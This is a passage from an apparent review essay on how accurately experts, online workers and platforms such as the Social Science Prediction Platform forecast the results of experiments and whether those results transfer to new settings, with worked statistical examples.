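The online workers made much larger errors than the experts but ranked the treatments just as well. This happened because many of them guessed too low for every treatment, which increased their errors but didn't change the order. A quarter of them gave forecasts averaging at least 200 points below the true average, possibly because the sliders on the survey page started towards the left. DellaVigna and Pope connect the good rankings with psychological evidence that people are better at comparing things than at judging their absolute size.

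This doesn't explain why the online workers' pooled ranking was better than the experts', when individuals in the two groups ranked about equally well. The most likely reason is that the workers' mistakes were more varied than those of experts who had read the same papers, so more of them cancelled out. The larger number of workers doesn't explain the difference, since random samples of 208 of them still averaged 0.94.

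A short track record identified good forecasters better than a credential did. DellaVigna and Pope used accuracy on the 4-cent treatment, along with time taken, stated confidence and similar measures, to pick the most promising fifth of each group. They then scored these people on the other 14 treatments. In pools of twenty, selected online workers missed by 81 points and selected students by 76, compared with 101 for unselected experts. Selecting among the experts made little difference.

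The experts had predicted little of this. They expected the 15 most-cited among them to be more accurate than the rest, and PhD students to be less accurate.

DellaVigna and Pope warn that experts might have a larger advantage where institutional details matter, as in health insurance, or when they have more time to think. Both conditions are common in decisions about a new setting. A development economist may be much better than an undergraduate at guessing what a loan officer in Bangladesh will do to meet a target, even if no better at guessing how hard people will press keys for the Red Cross.

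### How the question changes the answer

A forecast also depends on how someone asks for it. In *Forecasting the Results of Experiments*, DellaVigna, Otis and Vivalt (2020) tested this while building the SSPP. They collected 772 predictions from 106 researchers and practitioners about three field experiments that had not yet produced results. The experiments concerned home visits to encourage HIV testing in Mozambique, teacher training in Rwanda, and transfers of cash and other aid to poor households in Burkina Faso. DellaVigna and colleagues randomly varied four features of the survey.

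| Feature of the survey | Versions | Average forecast (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| Effect used in a worked example | 0.1 SD or 0.3 SD | 0.16 or 0.17 |
| Units | Raw units or SD | 0.16 or 0.17 |
| Way of answering | Typed number or slider | 0.16 or 0.17 |
| Range of the slider | ±0.5 SD or ±1 SD | 0.12 or 0.21 |

Only the slider's range affected the forecasts, and its effect was large. People given the wide slider made larger forecasts throughout, either because they took its range as a hint about plausible effects or because its end points influenced them without their noticing. The difference was not simply a result of the narrow slider cutting off large forecasts, since only one person moved it to its maximum.

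The difference of 0.09 SD is large for this field. DellaVigna and colleagues compare their overall average forecast, 0.16 SD, with an average effect of 0.12 SD in 635 results from development programmes. The average forecast matched that effect with the narrow slider and was nearly twice as high with the wide one. Some of the over-optimism in other surveys could therefore come from the answer scale. DellaVigna and colleagues also conclude that 15 to 30 forecasters are enough for a precise average in projects like these, but adding forecasters would not remove a bias that the slider causes in all of them.

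Forecasters usually see all the treatments, whereas each participant in the experiment sees only one. In *The Impact of Joint versus Separate Prediction Mode on Forecasting Accuracy* (2022), Imas, Jung and colleagues tested whether this difference affects forecasting accuracy. They asked some online forecasters to predict how people would perform at every level of pay, and asked others about a single level without mentioning the rest.

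In the first experiment, workers searched for pictures of exotic flowers and earned either 2 or 10 cents for each link. The higher rate produced 2.6 more links per worker. Forecasters who saw both rates expected a difference of 8.4 links. Among those who saw only one rate, the average forecast for 10 cents was 1.9 links higher than the average forecast for 2 cents.

In the second, workers moved sliders on a screen to given positions for 1, 5 or 10 cents per ten sliders, and higher pay made no detectable difference to how many they completed. Forecasters who saw all three rates expected workers to complete about 9 more sliders at 5 cents than at 1 cent, and about 10 more again at 10 cents. The forecasts of people who saw only one rate implied increases of about 2 and 3. Imas and colleagues also asked 108 people to act as managers and choose the rate that would maximise their profit. The 1-cent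 rate was the most profitable, but 55% chose 5 cents, and the managers earned $10.41 on average when they could have earned $12.76.

The third experiment repeated four of DellaVigna and Pope's key-pressing treatments with 1,961 new workers.

| Increase from 1 to 10 cents per 100 points | Change in DellaVigna and Pope's experiment | Change in the new experiment | Forecast when seeing all treatments | Forecast when seeing one treatment |
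|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid to the worker | +146 | −48 | +263 | +53 |
| Paid to the Red Cross | +11 | −70 | +149 | −81 |

Neither change in the new experiment was statistically significant. Once again, forecasters who saw all the treatments expected money to matter much more than it did. In the first row, a forecast of no change from the original gain of 146 points would have been further from the new result than the forecast from people who had seen only one treatment.

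Asking each forecaster about only one treatment requires a separate group for each treatment, which is difficult when few experts exist. Imas and colleagues suggest that showing forecasters all the treatments could still help when the aim is to rank them, or when the experiment's participants know about the alternatives. Their forecasters were members of the public, so the size of the distortion may differ among experts.

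The same distortion could affect forecasts of transfer, although nobody in these experiments compared two settings. An expert who is asked how an effect will differ between two cities considers both at once and may exaggerate the difference. That may be why the experts in DellaVigna and Pope's later study overestimated the variation between groups.

### A discouraging pilot

Ahrenshop, Golden and colleagues (2023), in *Inaccurate forecasting of a randomized controlled trial*, studied how forecasters use a pilot, a small-scale test of a programme in the place where it will run. Three of the four researchers had run a trial in the Pakistani province of Khyber Pakhtunkhwa, in which provincial politicians recorded phone messages to their constituents. Some messages ended with a question that people could answer by pressing a key. In a follow-up call, some households heard how the politician had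 responded to the answers and others heard a general thank-you. Neither the calls nor the responsive follow-ups significantly changed what people thought of the politician, the government or their own power to hold politicians to account. A pilot with one politician and 1,200 households had also found no significant effects.

The 280 forecasters were mostly political scientists, along with staff of a research institute in Pakistan. Their average forecasts were too high for all six effects.

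| Effect (SD) | Pilot | Full trial | Average forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call, on view of the politician | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| Call, on view of the government | −0.05 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Call, on accountability | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| Responsive follow-up, on view of the politician | 0.01 | −0.02 | 0.10 |
| Responsive follow-up, on view of the government | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Responsive follow-up, on accountability | 0.05 | −0.01 | 0.06 |

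The forecasts missed by 0.07 SD on average. Copying the pilot's result would have missed by about 0.06 SD, and forecasting zero by about 0.01 SD. The forecasters made these forecasts before seeing the pilot's results. Some knew that a pilot had taken place, but this made no difference to their forecasts.

Ahrenshop and colleagues tested whether the pilot's results influenced forecasts on a different question, how many households would take part. A random half of the forecasters learned that the pilot had found no effects before they forecast participation, and the other half learned this afterwards. Among forecasters who said they were unfamiliar with research on technology and governance, those who knew the pilot's results expected 40% of the households that picked up the phone to answer the politician's question, while those who didn't know them expected 56%. Forecasters who said they were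 familiar with the research expected about 53% whether or not they knew the results. In the experiment, 24% of the households that picked up answered the question.

The self-declared experts therefore ignored information that moved everyone else's forecasts in the right direction. This is a serious failing when predicting transfer, because a local pilot is one of the few sources of the facts about the target setting that a transport calculation needs. An expert who doesn't respond to a pilot is in effect forecasting only from the source setting and general experience.

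The evidence for this failing is weaker than it first looks, though. The forecasters who saw the pilot's results early had also answered other questions first, so Ahrenshop and colleagues can't separate the effect of seeing the results from the effect of answering those questions. The results covered people's opinions but not participation rates, so forecasters had to guess what they implied about participation. Knowing about the pilot also lowered forecasts of how many people would answer the phone, from 51% to 46%, further from the true figure of 73%. Experts reacted no differently from the other forecasters on that question.

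An expert might also have had good reasons not to move. Ahrenshop and colleagues themselves considered that forecasters might expect the researchers to have fixed whatever went wrong before expanding the programme. And someone who already knows a lot should react less to one more result. If a forecaster's uncertainty has variance *V* and the pilot's has variance *U*, the best revised forecast is

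old forecast + [*V*/(*V* + *U*)] × (pilot result − old forecast).

Suppose a novice and an expert both expect an effect of 0.08 SD, and a pilot with a standard error of 0.10 finds zero. A novice whose own uncertainty is also 0.10 should move halfway to zero, to 0.04, while an expert whose uncertainty is 0.05 should move only a fifth of the way, to about 0.06. When the question is about many politicians, a pilot with a single politician also has a large *U*, however many households it includes.

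This defence can justify making a small revision but not making none, and it works only if the expert's confidence is justified. That confidence wasn't justified for predictions about answering the politician's question. According to Ahrenshop and colleagues, earlier programmes that used technology to encourage political engagement typically had participation rates below 10%, yet people who said they knew this research expected 53%.

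A broader objection is that one trial with no effect is a narrow test. Any forecaster who expects programmes to do some good will look too optimistic when one fails, and those who ignored a discouraging pilot would have looked right if the full trial had succeeded. Ahrenshop and colleagues argue that someone with no special knowledge should forecast zero, because about half of published trials in economics find no significant effect. But the other half do find effects. The forecasts here were between 0.05 and 0.10 SD, all below the 0.12 SD average that DellaVigna and colleagues cite for development programmes, so they would have been slightly pessimistic for a typical programme. To find out whether experts undervalue local evidence, researchers would need many trials with pilots, including some in which the pilot failed and the programme later worked.

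## The record across many studies

To find out which forecasting errors recur, researchers need forecasts of many unrelated studies, preferably with some people forecasting more than one. DellaVigna and Vivalt built the Social Science Prediction Platform (SSPP) to collect such forecasts.

### How the platform works

The Social Science Prediction Platform (SSPP) opened in July 2020, and the Berkeley Initiative for Transparency in the Social Sciences manages it. Its founders chose surveys over a prediction market, in which people trade contracts that pay out if a stated result occurs. According to the platform's *FAQ*, they wanted independent estimates, and traders in a market can see what others think before committing themselves.

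A researcher who wants forecasts writes a description of the study, usually one or two pages long, and a survey that takes 10 to 15 minutes to complete. In its *Forecasting Survey Guide*, the Social Science Prediction Platform asks researchers to mark "key questions", whose results they agree to report when the study is finished. They can open the survey to people they invite, to anyone with a researcher account or to the public. They can collect forecasts any time before they know the results, even after all the data are in.

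Many teams limit answers to between −1 and +1 SD, according to the guide. When DellaVigna and colleagues tested survey formats, a wide slider with that range raised forecasts, so answer scales may account for some of the optimism on the platform.

The Social Science Prediction Platform's *Top Forecasters* (2025) ranks users by their average error, but only if they have made at least ten numeric forecasts across at least five studies. To compare forecasts across studies, the platform divides the gap between forecast and result by the outcome's standard deviation before the intervention. The most active user had made 647 predictions in 80 studies by August 2025.

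Since 2023 the Social Science Prediction Platform (SSPP) has also paid a panel of forecasters, which graduate students, faculty and other researchers can apply to join. According to the platform's *About the Forecasting Panel*, members earn $200 for each half-year in which they answer at least 80% of the surveys, and after a year the more accurate half receive another $300. The 80% requirement makes members easier to compare, because they can't answer only the surveys that look easy or familiar.

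### What the first 100 projects show

DellaVigna and Vivalt analysed all 100 projects posted between 2020 and 2024. More than 4,700 people made 53,298 forecasts on 1,482 key questions, or about 36 per question. Results were available for 66 of the projects. Forecasters overestimated effects on average, but the average forecast predicted well which effects would be larger. A charity could use such forecasts to decide which programme to test first, but should expect a smaller benefit than the forecasters predict.

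Academics were more accurate than non-academics, though DellaVigna and Vivalt described the difference as slight in the first version of their paper. In *Expertise and Prediction Accuracy*, Grewenig, Gruendler and colleagues (2026) found a much larger gap when they asked 127 economists and 6,200 German households to predict the results of an experiment on education policy. The households were far less accurate about both average outcomes and treatment effects. The most likely explanation is that the households were a representative sample of the public, whereas non-academics on the SSPP had chosen to forecast research results.

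Expertise in a study's field did not improve accuracy, as DellaVigna and Pope also found in the key-pressing experiment. Perhaps the study description already contains most of what a specialist could use. Specialists may also have read more of a literature that exaggerates effects. However, people choose their fields, so comparing experts with others cannot isolate the effect of expertise. Franzoni and Stanaj (2026), in *Causal impact of content expertise on predictions of biomedical research outcomes*, set out to measure this effect for biomedical studies.

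Topic expertise is also different from local knowledge. By default, SSPP surveys end by asking forecasters separately whether they have done research on the topic and in the setting. For No Lean Season, the useful knowledge would have been about how the lender managed its staff, not about migration loans in general. A finding that topic expertise doesn't help is weak evidence about whether local knowledge does, and local knowledge matters more for predicting whether a result will transfer.

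Confident forecasters were less accurate than others. Vivalt (2025) wrote that this differs from most of the literature and that overconfident people drive the result. She and DellaVigna could see this because they followed individuals over time. Their finding is a reason not to pick the most confident of several advisers, but it doesn't imply that an adviser's forecasts get worse when they feel surer than usual. An overconfident adviser could be wrong more often than a cautious colleague and still be most accurate on the questions they feel surest about.

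A forecaster's track record was a better guide to their accuracy than their confidence was. People who were accurate in one study tended to be accurate in others, and DellaVigna and Vivalt identified a group of "superforecasters", people who are consistently among the most accurate. In the key-pressing survey, by contrast, different experts usually beat the pooled forecast from one treatment to the next. Lasting skill may be easier to detect in the SSPP because its forecasters differ more from each other and answer more varied questions.

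The paid panel was more accurate than other users, but people who made repeated forecasts without joining it were not. Practice alone doesn't seem to improve accuracy. The panel's advantage could come from the pay, or from the kind of person who applies to forecast most of the studies on a website for a year.

### How an informative forecast can lose to zero

Bowen's finding that 640 behavioural scientists did no better than simple rules seems to contradict the SSPP record. Besides the gym and flu studies, he used forecasts about 126 trials run by two American "nudge units", teams that test small changes in how organisations present choices. The 237 forecasters expected the nudges to raise the share of people doing what the unit wanted by an average of 4.98 percentage points, but the actual average was 1.61.

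Bowen also rescored the key-pressing forecasts and compared them with a crude rule. He drew straight lines between the three scores that the experts had seen, and assumed that workers would try as hard to earn a cent for the Red Cross as to earn one for themselves. Across all 15 treatments, this rule had a smaller squared error than the typical expert. It did worse than the experts' average forecast for the bonus of 1 cent per 1,000 points, where the rule implies a score of about 1,572, the average forecast was 1,657, and the actual score was 1,883.

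Bowen scored individual forecasts. The last column of the table adds what pooling them would achieve.

| Study | Squared error of individual scientists | Squared error of simple rule | Squared error of pooled forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gym visits | 6.02 | 0.03 (no effect) | At least 5.4 |
| Flu vaccination | 64.24 | 4.80 (no effect) | At least 5.8 |
| Nudge-unit trials | 54.59 | 7.48 (no effect) | At least 11.4 |
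| Key-pressing | 49,884 | 34,639 (straight lines) | 12,606 |

The "at least" figures are the squares of the forecasters' average error, which pooling cannot remove. For the nudge-unit trials, for example, the average error was 4.98 − 1.61 = 3.37 points, and 3.37² is 11.4. Pooling reverses the result for the key-pressing experiment, where the economists' combined forecast had little more than a third of the rule's squared error. For the other studies, where forecasters greatly overestimated small effects, a forecast of zero still has the smaller squared error.

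As the reminder-message example showed, ranking every treatment correctly isn't enough to beat a forecast of zero. Suppose someone expects five nudges to raise sign-ups by 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 percentage points, and the actual effects are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. The mean squared error is 18, compared with 6 for a forecast of zero. Writing *f* for the forecast and *e* for the actual effect,

average of (*f* − *e*)² = average of *e*² + average of *f*² − 2 × average of *fe*.

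A forecast of zero has an error equal to the average of *e*², so the forecaster does better than zero only if

(average of *fe*) / (average of *f*²) > 1/2.

In this example the ratio is 16/44, or 0.36. Multiplying every forecast by this ratio would minimize the squared error, reducing it from 18 to about 0.2. The original forecasts therefore contained nearly all the information needed for an accurate prediction, but on the wrong scale. This is how DellaVigna and Vivalt can find forecasts informative while Bowen finds them worse than useless as literal estimates.

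Bowen suggests several reasons for the optimism. Behavioural scientists mostly read published studies, which, by one estimate he cites, overstate the effects of nudges by a factor of six. People who doubt that behavioural science works may also be less likely to make a career of it. And a forecaster thinking about a message that praises gym members for their grit may forget that work schedules, moods and weather also affect whether they go.

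Experience may reduce the optimism a little. In the nudge-unit study, scientists who had run more than five trials overestimated effects by 2.20 points, 1.44 points less than those who had run none. The difference was not statistically significant, and even the experienced group's overestimate was larger than the average effect.

A forecast of effect size can be more accurate than simply predicting zero, however. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, reports a squared error of 0.021 for an AI model across 21 recent papers, against 0.040 for predicting zero and 0.035 for predicting the average effect in the other papers. Social scientists have also failed to beat simple statistical models on average, though they were predicting trends such as political polarisation rather than treatment effects.

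### Shrinking and weighting forecasts

If forecasters' errors are consistent enough, users of the forecasts can correct for them. The Social Science Prediction Platform's *Newsletters* recommend combining even a small group's forecasts, giving more weight to people with good records, and shrinking the result towards a realistic average.

Suppose three people forecast that a tutoring programme will raise test scores by 0.14, 0.28 and 0.42 SD. These numbers and the ones that follow are invented. The simple average is 0.28. In earlier studies, the three people's individual errors were independent of each other and had variances of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04. The best weights are proportional to one divided by each variance, or 100, 50 and 25, which gives shares of 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. The weighted forecast is

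(4/7) × 0.14 + (2/7) × 0.28 + (1/7) × 0.42 = 0.22.

With these weights, the remaining individual errors have a variance of about 0.0057, compared with 0.0078 for the simple average. Weighting does not reduce optimism that all three share.

Shrinking can correct that. Suppose that in earlier studies the weighted forecast averaged 0.16 SD, the actual effect averaged 0.10 SD and the calibration slope was 0.5. The corrected forecast is

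0.10 + 0.5 × (0.22 − 0.16) = 0.13.

The 0.10 removes the shared optimism. The slope of 0.5 halves the distance between this forecast and a typical one, because some of that distance is probably error. If a forecast equals the true effect plus a constant bias and an independent error, the slope is *V*/(*V* + *U*), where *V* is the variance of true effects across studies and *U* is the variance of the error. When *V* and *U* are equal, the slope is 0.5. The average forecast of a larger group has a smaller *U*, so it needs less shrinking.

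The correction makes a large difference when researchers use forecasts to decide how many people to recruit, which is one of the uses that DellaVigna and Vivalt propose. A standard calculation for two equal groups, with an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level, requires about

15.7/(effect in SD)²

people in each group. The simple average of 0.28 SD implies 200 people per group, and the corrected forecast of 0.13 SD implies about 930. If the true effect is 0.13, a trial with 200 people per group would have only about a one-in-four chance of detecting it.

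Much of the improvement can come from using a realistic average alone. In the nudge-unit study, a forecast of 1.61 points for every trial would have had a squared error of about 7.48 − 1.61² = 4.9, compared with 7.48 for a forecast of zero and a far larger error for the individual scientists. Nobody knew that average beforehand, and an estimate based on the academic literature would have been several times too high. The results of earlier forecasted studies are a safer source, provided the new study resembles them.

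Shrinking can also make forecasts worse for unusual programmes. The same formula reduces a forecast of 0.60 SD to 0.32, which is less accurate if the programme really is exceptional and the forecasters have recognised this. A slope estimated across many studies is right on average, but nobody can tell from the forecast alone whether a particular study is an exception.

### Choosing the better of two policies

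Applying the same shrinkage formula to every forecast doesn't change their order, so it can't help a ministry decide which of two programmes to run. Evans and colleagues reviewed 104 papers covering more than 3,000 outcomes and 41,000 forecasters. To test forecasts on this kind of choice, they took pairs of policies tested on the same outcome and checked whether the forecasts favoured the one with the larger effect.

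They compared six ways of combining the forecasts. Two were the mean and the median. The "optimistic" rule picks the policy with the highest single forecast, and the "pessimistic" rule picks the one whose lowest forecast is higher. "Plurality" picks the policy that more forecasters prefer. "Consensus" divides the mean forecast by the spread of the forecasts, which favours policies that forecasters agree about.

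The choice of rule can change which policy ranks higher. Suppose three people forecast gains of 1, 1 and 9 points from policy J and 2, 2 and 3 points from policy K. J ranks higher under the mean and the optimistic rule because of the single forecast of 9, while K ranks higher under the other four rules.

Evans and colleagues found that some of the methods beat random guessing, which would be right half the time. This is a modest success, since the task requires only a ranking. They also call forecasters' performance on certain tasks "weak-to-moderate".

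Part of the difficulty is that trial results are noisy. Suppose policy J is better than policy K by 0.02 SD, and the trial estimates the difference with a standard error of 0.05 SD. J will beat K in the trial only about 66% of the time, so even a forecaster who knew the true effects would be marked wrong in about a third of such comparisons. These mistakes also matter little, because the two policies are almost equally good. A ministry would learn more from a score that gave more weight to larger differences.

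Evans and colleagues report that 24 of the reviewed studies recruited forecasters through the SSPP, so the review is not fully independent of the SSPP record. They also found that economists collect forecasts far more often than other social scientists, mostly for field experiments.

### Which studies enter the record

Researchers decide whether to post a study on the SSPP, but some institutions prompt them to. The *Journal of Development Economics* encourages authors to post if it accepted their study before seeing the results, and the Russell Sage and Alfred P. Sloan foundations invite researchers who win new grants to do the same. A journal or funder has already judged these studies worth running, and their effects may differ from those of the programmes a ministry or charity must choose between.

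Researchers who suspect that their result will be surprising may also gain the most from collecting forecasts, because a trial that finds no effect is easier to publish if experts expected a large one. The platform's guide warns that collecting forecasts after the results are known can produce a set of unusual results, unless the researchers chose the outcomes in advance. Too many surprising results in the record would make forecasters look worse than they are. Bowen similarly argues that scientists tend to study questions without obvious answers, on which expertise may be of little use.

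The 34 projects without results could make the forecasts look more accurate than they were. Some of the studies may have been unfinished when DellaVigna and Vivalt did their analysis, but researchers who find no effect may also be slower to report their results. Suppose forecasts averaged 0.20 SD for all 100 projects, the 66 reported effects averaged 0.12 SD and the 34 missing effects averaged 0.03 SD. The average effect across all 100 would then be about 0.09 SD, so forecasts would be too high by 0.11 SD rather than the 0.08 SD seen in the reported results.

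Choosing studies from public registries avoids some of these problems, because authors don't decide whether to submit their work for forecasting. Vivalt chose trials this way to test AI models, though she could still use only those with public results and detailed enough plans.

Most projects test one programme in one place, which is the record's main weakness for judging transfer. There are exceptions, such as a survey about laptop-repair prices in four cities, but its forecasters predict all the cities before seeing any results. Nobody can therefore compare their forecasts with a simple forecast that the result from one city will hold in the next.

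Forecasters could therefore have a good record across different programmes without being able to predict whether a result will hold in a new place. Suppose they know the average effect of every type of programme, such as that cash grants raise spending by more than reminder letters raise tax payments, but know nothing about how effects vary from place to place. If differences between programmes account for three-quarters of the variance in effects and differences between places account for the rest, their forecasts will correlate with the results at √0.75, or about 0.87, but they will do no better than guessing at how any one programme's effect will change in a new place.

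## Repeating a study with new people, places or tasks

To test whether forecasters can predict how an effect will vary, researchers have to show them a result and then change something about the study, whereas in a direct replication researchers change as little as possible.

### Betting on replications

Some forecasts about replications come from prediction markets, where traders buy and sell a contract that pays $1 if the repeat finds a statistically significant effect in the original direction, and nothing otherwise. At a price of 60 cents, someone who thinks the repeat has a 75% chance of success expects to gain 15 cents per contract, so they buy. Their buying pushes the price up, and researchers read the final price as the probability that the repeat will succeed.

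With only a few dozen traders, buyers may struggle to find sellers, so organisers can have a computer program take the other side of every trade. One common rule is

price = e^(*q*/*b*) / (1 + e^(*q*/*b*)),

where *q* is the number of contracts on success that traders have bought, minus the number on failure, and *b* sets how much money it takes to move the price. If *b* is 100, the price starts at 50 cents. A trader who then buys 50 contracts pays about $28 and moves the price to 62 cents. People who know nothing about a study can leave its contract alone, whereas in a survey their guesses count as much as anyone's. But traders can also see the price and follow it.

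Markets and surveys have performed similarly. In a 2025 review, the correlation between forecasts and replication outcomes was 0.54 for markets and 0.47 for surveys. Markets did badly in NGS2, a social science programme run by the American defence research agency DARPA. Its traders bet on new experiments that tested established theories, so they had no earlier result from the same design to guide them. Forecasts published in 2025 about COVID-19 preprints were only somewhat better than chance at identifying which claims would replicate.

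For a replication, the no-change forecast is that every finding will repeat. When many findings fail, a forecaster can beat that forecast just by spotting the weak original studies. Location seems to matter little in these replications. DellaVigna and Pope note that the Many Labs projects, which repeated dozens of psychology findings in laboratories around the world, found limited evidence that success varied between laboratories.

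### Ten changes to one experiment

DellaVigna and Pope's study of how incentives rank in different groups also changed the task. In May 2018 they recruited 9,811 new online workers and reran 15 of their 2015 treatments in four versions. One version repeated the key-pressing task. In another, workers had ten minutes to type out soldiers' occupations from Second World War conscription cards. In a third, workers typed 40 cards for their basic pay and could then type up to 20 more, and the incentives applied only to these optional cards. The last version was the same as the third but had no consent form, so workers presumably didn't know they were in an experiment.

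The 55 experts saw the 2015 results and forecast ten rank-order correlations, each comparing the order of the 15 treatments in two groups or two versions.

| Comparison | Correlation if nothing changed | Experts' average forecast | Actual correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key-pressing in 2015 and 2018 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| Men and women | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.96 |
| Workers with and without a degree | 0.95 | 0.71 | 0.97 |
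| Workers up to 30 and over 30 | 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.98 |
| Workers in the US and India | 0.89 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| First and last five minutes of key-pressing | 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.97 |
| Optional cards with and without a consent form | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| Key-pressing and ten minutes of cards | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| Ten minutes of cards and optional cards | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.27 |
| Key-pressing and optional cards | 0.85 | 0.53 | 0.65 |

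The "if nothing changed" column gives a no-change forecast that allows for chance. Its average error over all ten comparisons was 0.10, compared with 0.17 for the experts' pooled forecast.

The experts' disadvantage came entirely from the first seven rows, where they missed by 0.16 and the no-change forecast missed by 0.06. In the last three rows, which compare different tasks or different ways of measuring work, the experts missed by 0.18 and the no-change forecast by 0.20. Resampling can't convert key presses into cards, so for those three no-change forecasts DellaVigna and Pope fitted a model of effort to the new data, which no forecaster could have had. They assumed that people's attitudes to charity, delay and risk stayed the same, but let the tasks differ in difficulty and noisiness. Someone who ignored chance and forecast a perfect correlation every time would have missed by 0.10 in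 the first seven rows, less than the experts did, but by 0.50 in the last three.

So the experts overestimated how much it mattered who took part. They can't have misjudged the role of chance in the comparisons by sex, education and age, because the survey gave them the figure of 0.95. DellaVigna and Pope suspect that selective publication misled them. Findings of a difference between men and women draw attention, while researchers who find none may not report that they looked.

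Another possibility is that many experts had no real view about these correlations and chose a number that seemed fairly high. They forecast a correlation of 0.72 between the first and last five minutes of the same task, done by the same people, about the same as their forecast for men and women. Online workers with no research background also gave forecasts between 0.64 and 0.73 for these four comparisons.

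The experts' forecast for India was nearly exact. This could be luck, since only 12% of the workers were in India and the actual correlation is imprecise. When DellaVigna and Pope made the same comparison using the optional cards, which they hadn't asked the experts about, the correlation was 0.72, close to the 0.76 they would expect if nothing had changed.

Rank-order correlation also ignores changes in the size of effects. The treatments came in almost the same order for men and women, but the gap in average scores between the least and most motivating treatments was about 850 points for men (from about 1,450 to nearly 2,300) and 550 for women (from about 1,500 to 2,050).

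### Noise and real change

The experts' largest error was in forecasting the correlation between the two ways of measuring work on the cards. They predicted 0.61, and it was 0.27. Most of the gap came from noise. Money hardly affected how fast people worked in the ten-minute version, where they typed about 54 cards with no bonus, 59 with the lowest rate of pay and 56 with the highest. In the optional version, they typed 8.6 extra cards with no bonus and 17.4 with the highest rate.

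When real differences between treatments are small, chance has more influence on their order. For ordinary correlations, the relationship is roughly

observed correlation = true correlation × √(*r*₁ × *r*₂),

where *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the shares of the variance between treatments that are real in each version. The standard errors imply that *r* was about 0.55 for the ten-minute cards and 0.92 for the optional ones. Even if the incentives had worked in exactly the same way in both, the correlation would have been only about 0.71. DellaVigna and Pope's model puts it lower, at 0.58.

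Half the forecasters saw the average output and standard errors for three rates of pay in each version, which was enough to see the problem. Those forecasters expected a correlation of 0.60, and the others expected 0.63. The experts also expected a lower correlation when both the task and the measure changed than when only the measure did, but it was higher. They seem to have counted the differences between the two versions and ignored how precisely each version measured its results. A researcher who does this may conclude that a result failed to carry over when the new study was too noisy to detect it.

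The task was an effect modifier for one incentive, an unconditional gift of 40 cents, though not for most of the others. In the key-pressing task, the gift ranked 14th out of 15, just above no bonus. In both versions with optional cards, it ranked third, ahead of a bonus of one cent for every two cards. Perhaps people who have received a gift feel that they should agree to extra work when asked, but don't feel that they should press keys faster.

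Averaging the forecasts helped less than it had in 2015, because the experts shared their main error. Individual experts missed by 0.20, only slightly more than the pooled forecast, and 42% of them beat it. Choosing experts by their past accuracy probably wouldn't help much either. Among the 35 people who made forecasts in both years, those who were more accurate in 2015 were no more accurate than the others in 2018. Confident experts did somewhat better than unconfident ones, but the most confident overstated their accuracy.

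In 2015, the experts overrated a 1% chance of $1, but this treatment ranked three to six places higher in all four of the 2018 versions than it had in 2015. They may have been right about how such lotteries usually work and unlucky in the experiment that tested them. They had also underrated the very small bonus, but it did not fall in the rankings in 2018, so the same explanation doesn't apply to that error.

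### Old findings in new periods

In *Examining the generalizability of research findings from archival data*, Delios, Clemente and colleagues (2022) studied this question using business records instead of experiments. Andrew Delios had built a large dataset on the foreign investments of Japanese companies, and many researchers had published papers using part of it. He and his colleagues tested one finding from each of 29 papers in the years and countries that the original researchers had left out. One paper had found that subsidiaries in Shanghai, a commercial centre, survived longer than those in Beijing, the political capital. The team looked for the same pattern in Vietnam by comparing Ho Chi Minh City with Hanoi.

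These findings are mostly associations, not treatment effects. The researchers counted a positive finding as holding if the new data showed a statistically significant result in the same direction. Findings held in 23 of 42 tests in new periods and 4 of 10 in new countries. The team also repeated each analysis on the original data, but could reproduce the result for only 45% of the papers, possibly because published methods sections leave out details that were in the original code.

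| Result of repeating the analysis on the original data | Held in a new period | Held in a new country |
|---|---|---|
| Same result | 16 of 19 | 4 of 7 |
| Different result | 7 of 23 | 0 of 3 |

The best predictor of whether a finding would carry over was whether rerunning the original analysis reproduced it. Someone who predicted that every finding would hold in new periods would have been right 55% of the time. Someone who first reran the original analyses, and predicted success only for findings that reproduced, would have been right in 32 of the 42 tests, or 76%. Neither method requires knowledge of Japanese companies or of how the world economy had changed.

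Before seeing any of the new results, 238 scientists read the original papers and gave the probability that each finding would hold in another period. Their average forecast was 57%, and 55% of the findings held. They also had some idea of which findings would hold, since their forecasts were higher for the ones that did.

Delios and colleagues also asked the same scientists whether the original analyses would reproduce. The scientists expected 71% to succeed, but only 45% did, and their forecasts had little relation to which ones succeeded. The two averages suggest that the scientists were partly right by accident. They trusted the original results too much, but they also expected a change of period to lower a finding's chance of success by 14 percentage points, when the findings held at least as often in new periods as in the original data. Like the experts who worried about age and education,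 the scientists seem to have overestimated how much the setting mattered.

Taken literally, a no-change forecast gives every finding a 100% chance of holding, which would produce a Brier score of 0.45. The scientists almost certainly beat that, since their forecasts averaged 57% and tended to be higher for findings that held. But answering 50% every time would also beat it, with a score of 0.25, and the averages don't show whether the scientists did better than that. Some error was unavoidable. Where the team could calculate it, a new test had on average only about a two-in-three chance of detecting an effect as large as the original. The scientists also made no forecasts about new countries or the size of effects, which a company or ministry considering a move abroad would most like to know.

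### How far effects vary between programmes

Both studies found that results varied less than experts expected. Evaluations of development programmes give the opposite impression. In *How Much Can We Generalize From Impact Evaluations?*, Vivalt (2020) measured how much the results of similar programmes differ, using the database of 635 papers described earlier. She had collected it through AidGrade, her non-profit research organisation (*What do 600 papers on 20 types of interventions tell us*). Collins points out that applied behavioural science has few systematic studies of this kind, so development research is the main source of them.

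Vivalt found large variation within each type of programme. Her earlier estimate was that a prediction from past studies will typically miss by more than 100% of the effect. For example, if the results for a type of programme followed a bell curve with a standard deviation equal to their average, about one new result in six would be negative, and another one in six would be more than twice the average.

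Some of the variation is predictable. Government-run programmes have smaller effects than those run by academics or charities, even after allowing for sample size, and accounting for such characteristics appreciably reduces the unexplained variation. An adviser who knows only who will run a new programme can therefore predict its effect better than by using a plain average of past results.

Variation on this scale also weakens the no-change forecast. Let *V* be the variance of true effects across places, and let ρ (the Greek letter rho) be the correlation between the effects in the source and the target. A forecaster who knows the average effect across all places and predicts it every time has an expected squared error of *V*. For one who copies the source effect, it is

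2*V*(1 − ρ) + *U*,

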